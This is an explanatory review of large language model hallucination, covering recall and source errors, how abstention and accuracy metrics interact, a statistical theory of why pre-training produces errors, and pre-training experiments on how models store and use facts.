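# Reducing hallucination by changing the base model or by adding prompts and retrieval: which gains generalise

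## Hallucination, the parts of an AI system, and what it means for a fix to generalise

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact, such as an invented date or a summary that reverses the article it summarises. Developers try to make hallucinations rarer by changing what the model first learns from text, by training it further, or by adding instructions, documents or checks around an unchanged model. All three approaches can reduce hallucinations on a test, but it is harder to tell whether the reduction will hold for other questions, other kinds of writing or another model, because a score can fall for different reasons.

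### Recall errors and source errors

A recall error is a hallucination about the world, made when the model answers from what it learned in training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for first author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. Nothing in the conversation could have exposed the mistake, so a reader would have had to look the date up.

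A source error is a hallucination in which the model's account of a supplied document says something the document does not support. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary says the FDA rejected it. A reader can catch this error by comparing the summary with the article, without consulting any other source.

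A source error can be factually true. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines unfaithful output as anything inconsistent with the given source, whether or not it is factually correct. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town. A model that answers Paris when asked where the games took place according to the document has made a source error, even though the games did take place in Paris.

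Researchers label roughly this split "extrinsic" against "intrinsic" or "factuality" against "faithfulness". *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recounts how the meanings of these terms have shifted over time. Researchers also disagree about what counts as hallucination. Bang and colleagues apply the term only to output that is inconsistent with the training data or the supplied text, whether or not it is false. Suppose a user asks in late 2024 for the most recent Summer Olympics, and a model whose training text ends in September 2023 answers Tokyo. On their account, this is a factual failure but not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. The distinction has some merit, since stale data and invention probably need different remedies. But outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, and the user receives a false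 statement either way. Under the definition above, the Tokyo answer is a recall error.

Giving the model a relevant document may remove a recall error, but it also makes possible a source error that could not have occurred before. Someone who counts only one of these types may record an improvement when some of the errors have just changed type.

### Where developers can intervene

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The base model is the model after pre-training, including any continued pre-training, but before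 anyone trains it to act as an assistant. Changing the base model, for instance by pre-training it on different or additional text, changes what it has had the chance to learn.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, preferences or rewards. Like pretraining, it changes the model's weights, but it usually uses far less data. Much of its effect is on the style and length of the model's answers, and on whether the model answers at all. Post-training can encourage or discourage abstention, which is declining to answer or saying that one does not know.

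Scaffolding is everything added around a model whose weights stay fixed, including instructions, retrieved documents, web search, repeated sampling and checking steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word a little more narrowly, for the software that lets a model plan and use tools, but it makes the same distinction between a model and a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. When an operator removes the scaffolding, its benefit is lost, whereas a change to the weights carries over to every product that uses the model.

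The technical literature also uses "post-training" in a wider sense. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) applies the term to 48 techniques for modifying an existing model, including prompting and retrieval. The paper's underlying question of what a technique modifies is more useful for sorting hallucination fixes than this broad label. A technique can modify the weights, the input text, the intermediate values the model computes, or the search through possible answers. Most borderline methods are easier to classify by asking whether the weights change and, if so, when.

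Continued pre-training takes a finished base model and trains it on more text, typically from one field. The model still learns by predicting the next word, and its weights change, so this counts as a change to the base model. Mid-training has no standard definition, as Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. They use the term for an intermediate phase that mixes specialised data with general pre-training text, which makes continued pre-training the limiting case with no general text. Mid-training comes before post-training, so it also counts towards the base model. However, its data often include text formatted as instructions and responses, so the model may have practised answering questions before post-training begins. Crediting a later improvement to post-training alone therefore requires knowing whether mid-training included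 such data.

Some methods depend on both training and choices made at deployment. Developers use post-training to teach reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, but the benefit also depends on how much computation the operator allows for each answer. Training a model to search the web is similar, because the skill is stored in the weights but helps only when browsing is switched on. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, describes training GPT-5 both to browse effectively and to make fewer errors when it relies on internal knowledge.

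Two further methods work inside the network. Activation steering adjusts the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. It still belongs with scaffolding because it leaves the weights unchanged. Knowledge editing rewrites selected weights to change a particular fact, so it is closest to post-training. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as likely falsehood, from a model's activations. Unlike steering and editing, it does not affect the model's answers unless a developer adds a step that uses its output.

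### Knowing more or answering less

A model can give fewer wrong answers because it knows more or because it abstains more, and a count of errors alone can't distinguish the two. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law and health, grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or an abstention. The three measures that follow use the number of responses in each grade, written c, p, i and a respectively.

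- **Accuracy** is correct answers as a share of all questions: A = c / (c + p + i + a).
- **Wrong-answer share** is wrong answers as a share of all questions: W = i / (c + p + i + a).
- **Conditional hallucination rate** is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct: H = i / (p + i + a).

The last of these isolates what happens when the model fails to produce the right answer. A model that always guesses wrongly in that situation scores 100%, and one that always abstains scores zero. Multiplying out the definitions gives a simple identity:

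W = (1 − A) × H

The wrong-answer share falls if accuracy rises, if the conditional rate falls, or both. More knowledge lowers the share by raising accuracy. More abstention lowers it mainly by reducing the conditional rate, though it can also reduce accuracy when the model withholds answers that would have been right.

OpenAI's own figures for SimpleQA make a good worked example. *Introducing SimpleQA* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single checkable answer. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. A response that names Wout Weghorst is correct, one that names Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A wrong name counts as incorrect even when it is hedged, as in a response that gives Weghorst and adds, without being sure, that van Dijk also scored. SimpleQA has no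 grade for partly correct answers, so p is zero.

OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025), which shares its title with the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, a newer and similarly small model. The first three rows below are OpenAI's, and the last follows from them.

| SimpleQA result | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
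| Accuracy | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong-answer share | 75% | 26% |
| Abstentions | 1% | 52% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 75 / (75 + 1) = 99% | 26 / (26 + 52) = 33% |

The two models are almost equally accurate, with the older one slightly ahead. The wrong-answer share drops by 49 points, which on 4,326 questions means about 2,100 fewer wrong answers. The identity shows that abstention accounts for the entire improvement. If accuracy had moved from 24% to 22% while the conditional rate stayed at 99%, the wrong-answer share would have risen slightly, to 77%. If accuracy had stayed at 24% while the conditional rate fell to 33%, the share would have fallen to about 25%. A model that guessed as freely as o4-mini would need an accuracy of about 74% to get its wrong-answer share down to 26%.

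The newer model's abstentions look well aimed. If o4-mini had declined about half the questions at random, its accuracy would have fallen to roughly 12%, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half and still got 22% right. If the two models contain about the same facts, which the table cannot confirm, the newer one was mostly withholding answers that would have been wrong. That is useful, but it is different from learning more facts. Accuracy alone would not show this benefit, because it gives a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" the same zero. Accuracy still has to be reported alongside W and H, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect zero on both.

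Faulty questions in SimpleQA could hardly produce the 49-point gap in errors, though they are reason enough to ignore a two-point gap in accuracy. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the items are flawed. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports incorrect labels, repeated questions and a skewed choice of topics, and provides a cleaner set of 1,000 questions.

Sources use "hallucination rate" for different quantities, so their figures may not be comparable even when the column headings match. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* uses it for the share of SimpleQA questions answered wrongly, which is 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Jackson and colleagues use it for the conditional rate, which would be 33% for the same model. For long answers, the system card uses it for the percentage of individual factual claims that contain an error.

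The SimpleQA figures also don't show which change to the model produced the abstentions. The system card presents gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini and reports a "significant improvement in abstention behavior", but doesn't trace the improvement to a stage of training. The two models may differ in their base models, their post-training or both. Separating the individual and joint effects of these changes requires a crossed design, an experiment that tests every combination of them. That means building and testing four models, one for each pairing of an old or new base model with an old or new post-training recipe. A comparison of two finished products includes only the all-old and all-new combinations.

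### Four senses of "generalise"

A transfer test measures an intervention on tasks, topics or models that were not used to build it. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how NLP researchers test for transfer, distinguishes six types, including transfer across subject domains and across tasks. For hallucination fixes, it is more practical to test transfer to other facts, other kinds of task, other models and real use, and a fix can succeed on any one of these and fail on the rest.

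**Other facts.** The format stays the same and the subject matter changes. Whether a gain carries over should depend on which factor in the identity the fix changed. A gain in knowledge helps only with the facts learned, so learning that Weghorst scored against Argentina does not help a model answer a question about Kalai's birthday. A habit of abstaining could in principle apply to any question, but only if the model can tell what it does not know about the new subject as well as it could about the old. Test sets can also make a fix look better than it is if they are too narrow or leak into training data. Bang and colleagues generate fresh questions for each evaluation to guard against leakage. Jackson and colleagues found that the leading models in their six subject areas came from three different laboratories, and warn that their grouping of models by knowledge and reliability may not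 hold on questions of a different difficulty.

**Other kinds of task.** Short questions, long answers, summaries and citations make different demands. On a short question the model can abstain with one sentence. In a biography it has to leave out or qualify one doubtful date among thirty sound ones, and a model that has learned to abstain from whole questions may not do this. When OpenAI released SimpleQA, it left open whether accuracy on short answers goes together with accuracy in long ones. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that it does. It reports putting the same factual questions to 16 models, alone and as part of longer requests, and finding systematic disagreement between the answers. A model may have Einstein's date of birth in its weights and give it correctly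 when asked, yet get it wrong when writing about his life. Summaries test for source errors, which a fix aimed at recall may not reduce at all. Citations can contain both kinds of error, since the model may invent a publication or cite a real one for something it does not support.

**Other models.** An operator can move a prompt or a retrieval tool to another model unchanged and test it there. A change to pre-training or post-training can't be moved this way. A second laboratory can copy the training recipe, but it must train its own model to find out whether the recipe works. Either kind of fix may fail on the new model. For example, an instruction to answer only when confident can help only if the model's confidence is related to its accuracy, and DeepSeek-V3 produced three wrong birthdays despite being given such an instruction.

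In real use, people ask vaguer questions than test designers do, often about several things at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in practice, and attributes it to tests that are outdated, too narrow, or contaminated because models have trained on the questions. For SimpleQA, OpenAI kept mostly questions that had already made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate, so o4-mini's 75% does not estimate how often it misled people in ordinary conversation. The system card's SimpleQA results also exclude web access, while ChatGPT browses by default, so they describe the model alone, not the system most people use.

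For these reasons OpenAI also tested GPT-5, with browsing switched on, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. These prompts have no answer key, so OpenAI used a language model with web access to look for factual errors. When people checked the claims this grader had extracted, their verdicts matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. That may well be right, but the grading in this test, which is the closest to real use, is still much less certain than grading against a list of 4,326 short answers.

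## Theory: which errors each kind of change can remove

The birthday question that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong three times is also a central example in a mathematical theory of hallucination. The theory first appeared in the September 2025 preprint, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published the peer-reviewed version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pre-training pushes a model towards some errors even when every training document is true, and that these errors persist because developers score models in a way that rewards guessing. The theory sorts errors by cause and isn't about generalisation, but a fix aimed at one cause may do little about the others.

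### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. A base model gives every text a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E. They assume that the training text contains no errors. This assumption favours the model, since real training text does contain errors, which would probably raise the error rate.

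They then turn to a task that looks easier, which is judging whether a given text is valid. Half of the test texts are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge: look up the probability it gives to a text, and accept the text if that exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The first theorem links the two tasks:

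err ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

So if a model's probabilities don't separate true from false, it will also write falsehoods. The proof handles the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. When the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test, 1/(2|E|). When the judge rejects a valid text, the model has given a text from the training distribution a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model still gives these low-rated texts, as a group, the same total probability as the training distribution does. Since each valid text in the group can account for at most 1/|E|, most of that total has to go to errors.

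The correction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other correction, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it rates above the threshold and those texts' share of the training distribution. Pre-training should keep this gap small because its objective, cross-entropy, penalises a model for giving low probability to text that occurs. If the model gave the whole group too much or too little probability, multiplying those probabilities by one common factor would lower the penalty, and training normally makes improvements this simple.

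The theorem's bound is nearly tight for a single unknown birthday. Suppose the training text never gives the date and the model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 days. Each date then has probability 1/365, below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects the true date along with the false ones and misclassifies half of the test. With no abstentions, δ is zero and the theorem gives err ≥ 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 363/364. The true error rate is 364/365, which is higher by less than 0.00001.

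### Facts that appear only once

To turn this into a prediction for a whole corpus, one needs to know how often people will ask about facts the corpus lacks. Alan Turing devised an estimator for this kind of problem: the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Their bound holds with at least 99% probability for any training algorithm:

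err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 statements of birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of a person's birthday. The singleton rate is 20%, so the rough prediction is that a base model will get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The rate is a share of statements, not of people. If the corpus instead gave the birthdays of 10,000 people, 2,000 of them once and 8,000 five times each, it would contain 42,000 statements and the rate would be 4.8%.

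At this scale, the 20% is an estimate, not a proven minimum. The term 2/364 lowers the bound by only half a percentage point, but the sampling term is (35 + 55.3)/100, or 0.90, which exceeds 0.20 and makes the bound negative. With 100 million statements, 20 million of them singletons, the sampling term falls to 0.015 and the guaranteed minimum is about 18%, less δ. A matching upper bound shows that some calibrated model would do no worse than just over 20%.

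The errors in this argument fall on people whose birthdays never appear in the training data. The argument uses the number of birthdays that appear once (2,000) only to estimate how common such people are. The model that Kalai and colleagues construct for the upper bound memorises every answer it has seen, even once, and guesses only on the rest. The 20% is therefore an error rate over questions asked in the same proportions as in the training data. The rate will be lower for a user who asks mostly about celebrities and higher for one who asks about private individuals.

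The result also requires facts to be arbitrary, meaning that each answer is random and independent of all the others. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows where the proof uses this assumption. Because the training data contain no information about an unseen answer, that answer could equally be drawn after training, so no training method can beat chance at guessing it. The theorem allows the training text to include honest "I don't know"s. A calibrated model reproduces them about as often as the source did but still guesses at the remaining unseen facts, so adding some abstentions to the corpus does not solve the problem.

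Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in simulations that hallucination rose roughly in line with the singleton rate. This supports the mechanism in a setting built to resemble the theorem's, but it can't show how much of a commercial model's error rate comes from unseen facts.

Some errors have other causes. Country capitals appear many times in any large corpus, so their singleton rate is near zero and models rarely get them wrong. But books and articles also tend to appear many times, on web pages, CVs and reference lists, and models still often invent references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database. Invented references don't contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, but the argument about facts seen only once doesn't explain this prominent kind of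 hallucination.

The OpenAI preprint uses the term "poor models" for cases where the information is available but the model represents it badly. For example, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks of several letters, so its input doesn't directly show the spelling. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out first and correctly answers 1. A third cause of error is false training text, which a model can reproduce accurately. Post-training already reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

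### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could remove the invented birthdays, because an assistant doesn't have to reproduce the frequencies of its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers measure progress. Accuracy scoring gives zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever the guess might be right. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an abstention could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

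Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. With a confidence threshold t, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). If a model has probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when q exceeds t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the OpenAI preprint mistakenly gives 2). A model that is 60% confident should then abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Under ordinary scoring it should answer, because its expected score is 0.6 from answering and 0 from abstaining.

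Stating the rule also helps settle whether the newer of the two small OpenAI models compared earlier on SimpleQA knew less or just answered fewer questions. Kalai and colleagues ran both models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on the test twice, the second time with an added instruction that wrong answers carried no penalty and that the model should make its best guess.

| SimpleQA result | GPT-5-mini, usual question | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, usual question | o4-mini, told to guess |
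|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.0% | 21.8% | 20.6% | 20.2% |
| Wrong-answer share | 20.8% | 76.7% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| Abstentions | 63.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

When both models guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher, so its lower accuracy on the usual questions came from answering fewer of them rather than from having less knowledge. One sentence in the prompt was enough to stop it from abstaining. This moved about 62% of the questions from abstention to an answer but raised accuracy by less than 6 points, so roughly nine in ten of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

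A second experiment partly supports the claim about incentives. Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when one point was deducted per wrong answer. The other three models' results moved in the same directions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected a useful fix. When the question stated the scoring rule, the fix improved scores at every penalty tried. But at zero penalty the researchers replaced it with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained, so that result isn't evidence about abstention.

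The experiment shows which method would rank higher on a scoreboard. It doesn't show that changing the scoreboard would produce models that hallucinate less, because nobody trained a model on the new rule. OpenAI's web article says current evaluation methods help hallucinations persist but don't directly cause them. The models also fell well short of the ideal behaviour. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, even though the question included the penalty, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

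### What the theory implies about generalisation

None of these theorems covers transfer to new topics or models, so the predictions that follow are inferences from them.

If facts are arbitrary, added pre-training data should help only with the facts it covers. Real facts are rarely so isolated. For instance, a surname is some evidence of nationality, so added data may also improve guesses about related facts. But this requires a pattern to learn, and a benchmark drawn from the same documents as the added data would not measure how far the improvement extends beyond them.

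A change to the data can also reduce errors without adding knowledge. Miao and Kearns gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of their corpus, and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The extra weight added no new facts, but it made the model less calibrated, which by the theorem lowers the minimum error rate. A laboratory that saw only the lower error rate might conclude that its model had learned more.

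An abstention rule is not tied to particular facts, so it may transfer more broadly, provided that the link between confidence and accuracy transfers too. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on questions about both chess history and pharmacology, but is right 80% of the time on chess and 50% on pharmacology. With a threshold of t = 0.75, it will answer both kinds of question, and would average 0.2 points per question on chess and −1 on pharmacology. Whether post-training preserves the link between confidence and accuracy from one topic to another is an empirical question.

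The argument about unseen facts applies when the model has no access to the answer, and retrieval can provide that access through a relevant document. The benefit should therefore extend to whatever the document collection covers, including events after training, and to any model that reads well enough. However, retrieval also introduces a risk of errors from the sources. The OpenAI preprint adds that search does little for miscalculations such as letter counting, and that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. A model that guesses freely may therefore keep guessing on questions the documents don't answer.

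Adding facts doesn't fix errors that come from a poor model. DeepSeek-R1 counts the letters in DEEPSEEK by spelling the word out. This method isn't specific to that word, so it should work on others, but it shouldn't help the model recall birthdays.

### Ways out of the bound

A model that always abstains makes no errors, and the theorem accounts for this through δ. If the training text always gives a date and the model always replies "I don't know", the model puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in the training distribution. Then δ equals 1 and the lower bound on errors falls below zero. The OpenAI preprint describes a less trivial case, a system that answers known questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and abstains on everything else. It concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Even for base models, the result depends on calibration,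 which ordinary pre-training encourages but does not guarantee.

This δ differs from the calibration that an abstention rule needs. It compares the probabilities a model gives to texts with how often those texts occur in training, and a model that abstains sensibly will often score badly on it. The threshold rule needs the model's confidence to match its accuracy. A developer can give up calibration as measured by δ and still keep confidence that matches accuracy, but post-training may damage both. The preprint reproduces plots in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions is well calibrated after pre-training, and warns that later reinforcement learning can make models less well calibrated.

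If abstention can always prevent hallucination, the useful question is how much a system can still answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines how large a class of inputs a hallucination-free system can be guaranteed to answer correctly. This is the theoretical counterpart of reporting accuracy alongside the share of wrong answers.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had earlier proved a similar but narrower bound, for a model that writes without prompts and cannot abstain. Their theorem left open whether a model could avoid hallucination just by being badly calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that it cannot. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data, and show that if true statements are rare among the unseen ones, most of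 that probability must fall on false statements. For example, if at most one unseen statement in 10,000 can be true, then with 99% probability at least 99% of the model's innovation is hallucination. More training data doesn't help if the model keeps innovating at the same rate.

The weak point in Das and Srivastava's argument is an assumption they share with Kalai and Vempala, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for statements that can be inferred from the training data. A model that has read that Ama was born in Accra, and that Accra is in Ghana, can correctly write the new sentence "Ama was born in Ghana". Das and Srivastava's experiment doesn't resolve this, since they trained very simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked judges whether each output could be a review, which tests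 form more than fact. They also suggest that feedback on outputs may reduce hallucination while innovation continues. Post-training supplies this kind of feedback, so their result is a weaker argument against post-training than it first appears.

Broader claims that hallucination is inevitable need similar care. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which offers its own impossibility theorem, reviews an argument from undecidability that models must hallucinate, but also reports a result that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible. Both can be true, because an error may be unavoidable on some input and still be vanishingly rare on the questions people ask. An operator choosing between fixes cares about how often errors occur on those questions.

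Another line of work examines how avoiding errors affects variety. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that an algorithm which sees only valid examples of a language can eventually produce only valid new ones. However, their algorithm does this by gradually restricting itself to a smaller part of the language, a failure known as mode collapse. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that, for broad classes of languages, an algorithm cannot achieve both validity and breadth, where breadth means covering all the valid examples not yet seen. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that, in a setting where timing matters, allowing some hallucination makes breadth possible, and that this hallucination can be kept sparse.

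These results are about abstract languages, but they point to a measurement problem in long answers, where a model can make fewer false claims by saying less, without ever abstaining. A model that writes biographies could halve its false claims by writing half as much, or by keeping to well-known dates and jobs. Its error rate per claim might fall too, so a test of long answers also needs to count the correct and useful claims that remain.

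## Experiments that change pre-training

To test most cleanly whether extra training text helps only with the facts it contains, researchers would pre-train two models that differ in one respect and compare their mistakes. Few can afford two full-size runs, so most have trained small models from scratch or continued pre-training a finished base model. Some reworded the training text or turned it into study material. Others changed the training objective or taught the model to look up facts in a separate store.

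To generalise, a pre-training gain must extend to other facts and other kinds of task, and it must survive post-training, which few of these experiments include. Most report accuracy, and none of the methods teaches a model to abstain, so when a model fails to answer correctly, it has probably given a wrong answer rather than declined to answer.

### Reciting a fact and being able to use it

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people to control every mention of every fact. Each person had a unique name, six attributes (such as birth date, university and employer) and a six-sentence biography built from templates. They pre-trained a model with 124 million parameters on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies.

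The model had learned the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the point where an attribute appears, it predicted the attribute's first token (a word or piece of a word) more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model with 682 million parameters failed in the same way after seeing each biography 1,350 times.

When the training data gave each person five biographies, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Rewording without shuffling raised accuracy to 41%, and shuffling the same six sentences five ways raised it to 70%.

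Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. With one biography per person, a probe identified someone's employer with only about 2% accuracy until the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned the employer as what follows a certain birth date, city and university, rather than as a fact about the person. A question supplies only the name, without those cues. The model reached 33% accuracy on birth dates, which always came straight after the name. After training on five reworded and shuffled biographies, a probe could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

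So a model can store a fact without being able to use it. The upper bound of Kalai and colleagues relies on a model that needs only one mention of a fact, but the model in this experiment was trained on facts hundreds of times and still could not use them. Such errors come from a poor model rather than missing data, and repeating the same text does not fix them.

When Allen-Zhu and Li reworded the biographies of only some people, whom they call celebrities, the model also became much better at answering questions about people whose biographies were left unchanged. It had presumably learned to associate facts with names in general. This is the clearest case here of a pre-training change helping with facts outside the altered data, although the training data still contained every fact tested.

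The gain appears after fine-tuning on questions, which is a simple kind of post-training. The experiment doesn't include training on preferences or rewards, and it tests only six fixed forms of short question, so it doesn't show whether the gain extends to long answers. The timing of the question data also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li put the questions about half of the people into pre-training itself, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. Their mix had four times as many questions as biographies, a far higher ratio than in ordinary pre-training. Still, the result suggests that question-and-answer text during mid-training could change how a model stores facts as well as how it replies.

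Storage capacity sets another limit. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that models can hold about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. The invented birth dates have 67,200 possible values, so each date takes about 16 bits to store, or eight parameters at that rate. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, by their estimate more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, but also a calculation that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

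Capacity figures from clean artificial data are therefore a poor guide to how many real facts a model will get right. The form of the data also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that starting each training document with its source's domain name, such as wikipedia.org, significantly increased how much a model could store. The model learned by itself which sources were rich in knowledge.

### When confident errors appear

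In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model on similar invented biographies and tracked it throughout training. They never repeated a biography word for word, and they tested the model on wordings it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting a memorised sentence.

The model first learned how common each value was overall, such as how often each city appeared as a birthplace. Its performance then stalled at the level of an ideal model that knows those frequencies and nothing about any individual. It started to learn facts about particular people only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the model was forming the attention patterns that link an attribute back to a name. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention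 patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

Once the model began to learn about the people in its training data, it also began to hallucinate, making confident wrong predictions about people who weren't in it. Before that, it spread its guesses over the possible values. Most guesses about unseen people are wrong either way, so the change harms the error rate less than it harms the confidence signal that abstention depends on. Some of that signal remained, because the model was still less confident about people it hadn't seen than about people it had.

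Changing the order of the data also helped. Training on a small group of people first, and on everyone afterwards, shortened the plateau and left the model with more knowledge at the end. The benefit was greatest when the data covered many people. A permanently uneven mix, where some people appeared much more often than others, also shortened the plateau but slowed learning about the rarest people. Neither change added text about new facts, so a laboratory that reordered its data could see fewer recall errors without broader coverage.

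Zucchet and colleagues measured predictions only inside biographies, so their results don't show whether gains transfer to other formats, such as answering questions. In their experiments, fine-tuning on new people erased much of the model's knowledge of the original ones within a few hundred steps, and mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. Fine-tuning on some of the original people caused no such loss. Whether a pre-training gain survives may therefore depend on how many new facts the later training introduces.

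### Study material instead of repetition

Rewording also works on a real model and real documents. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose ways to study a document, such as drawing up a timeline, linking its facts to related ones or quizzing itself. The model then carried out each strategy, and the researchers used the resulting text to continue training Llama 3.1 8B, an open base model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They compared this method, called Active Reading, with simpler uses of the same documents. Each method that generated text produced about 4 billion words.

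One test, SimpleWikiQA, consists of the 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose sources include a Wikipedia page, and Lin and colleagues trained on those pages. The other, FinanceBench, consists of questions about company filings, and for this test they trained on the filings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Extra training for Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench: finding information | FinanceBench: all questions |
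|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Repeated documents | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, told the kind of test | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

Telling the model what kind of test to expect made little difference, so the gain doesn't depend on tailoring the study material to the benchmark. Covering more answers doesn't explain it either. In a sample of 100 questions, the generated questions and answers covered the required facts slightly more often than the Active Reading text, yet the model learned less from them. Lin and colleagues suggest that variety is the cause, since the Active Reading texts overlapped least with one another. This fits the result from the invented biographies,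 but Lin and colleagues did not vary variety on its own.

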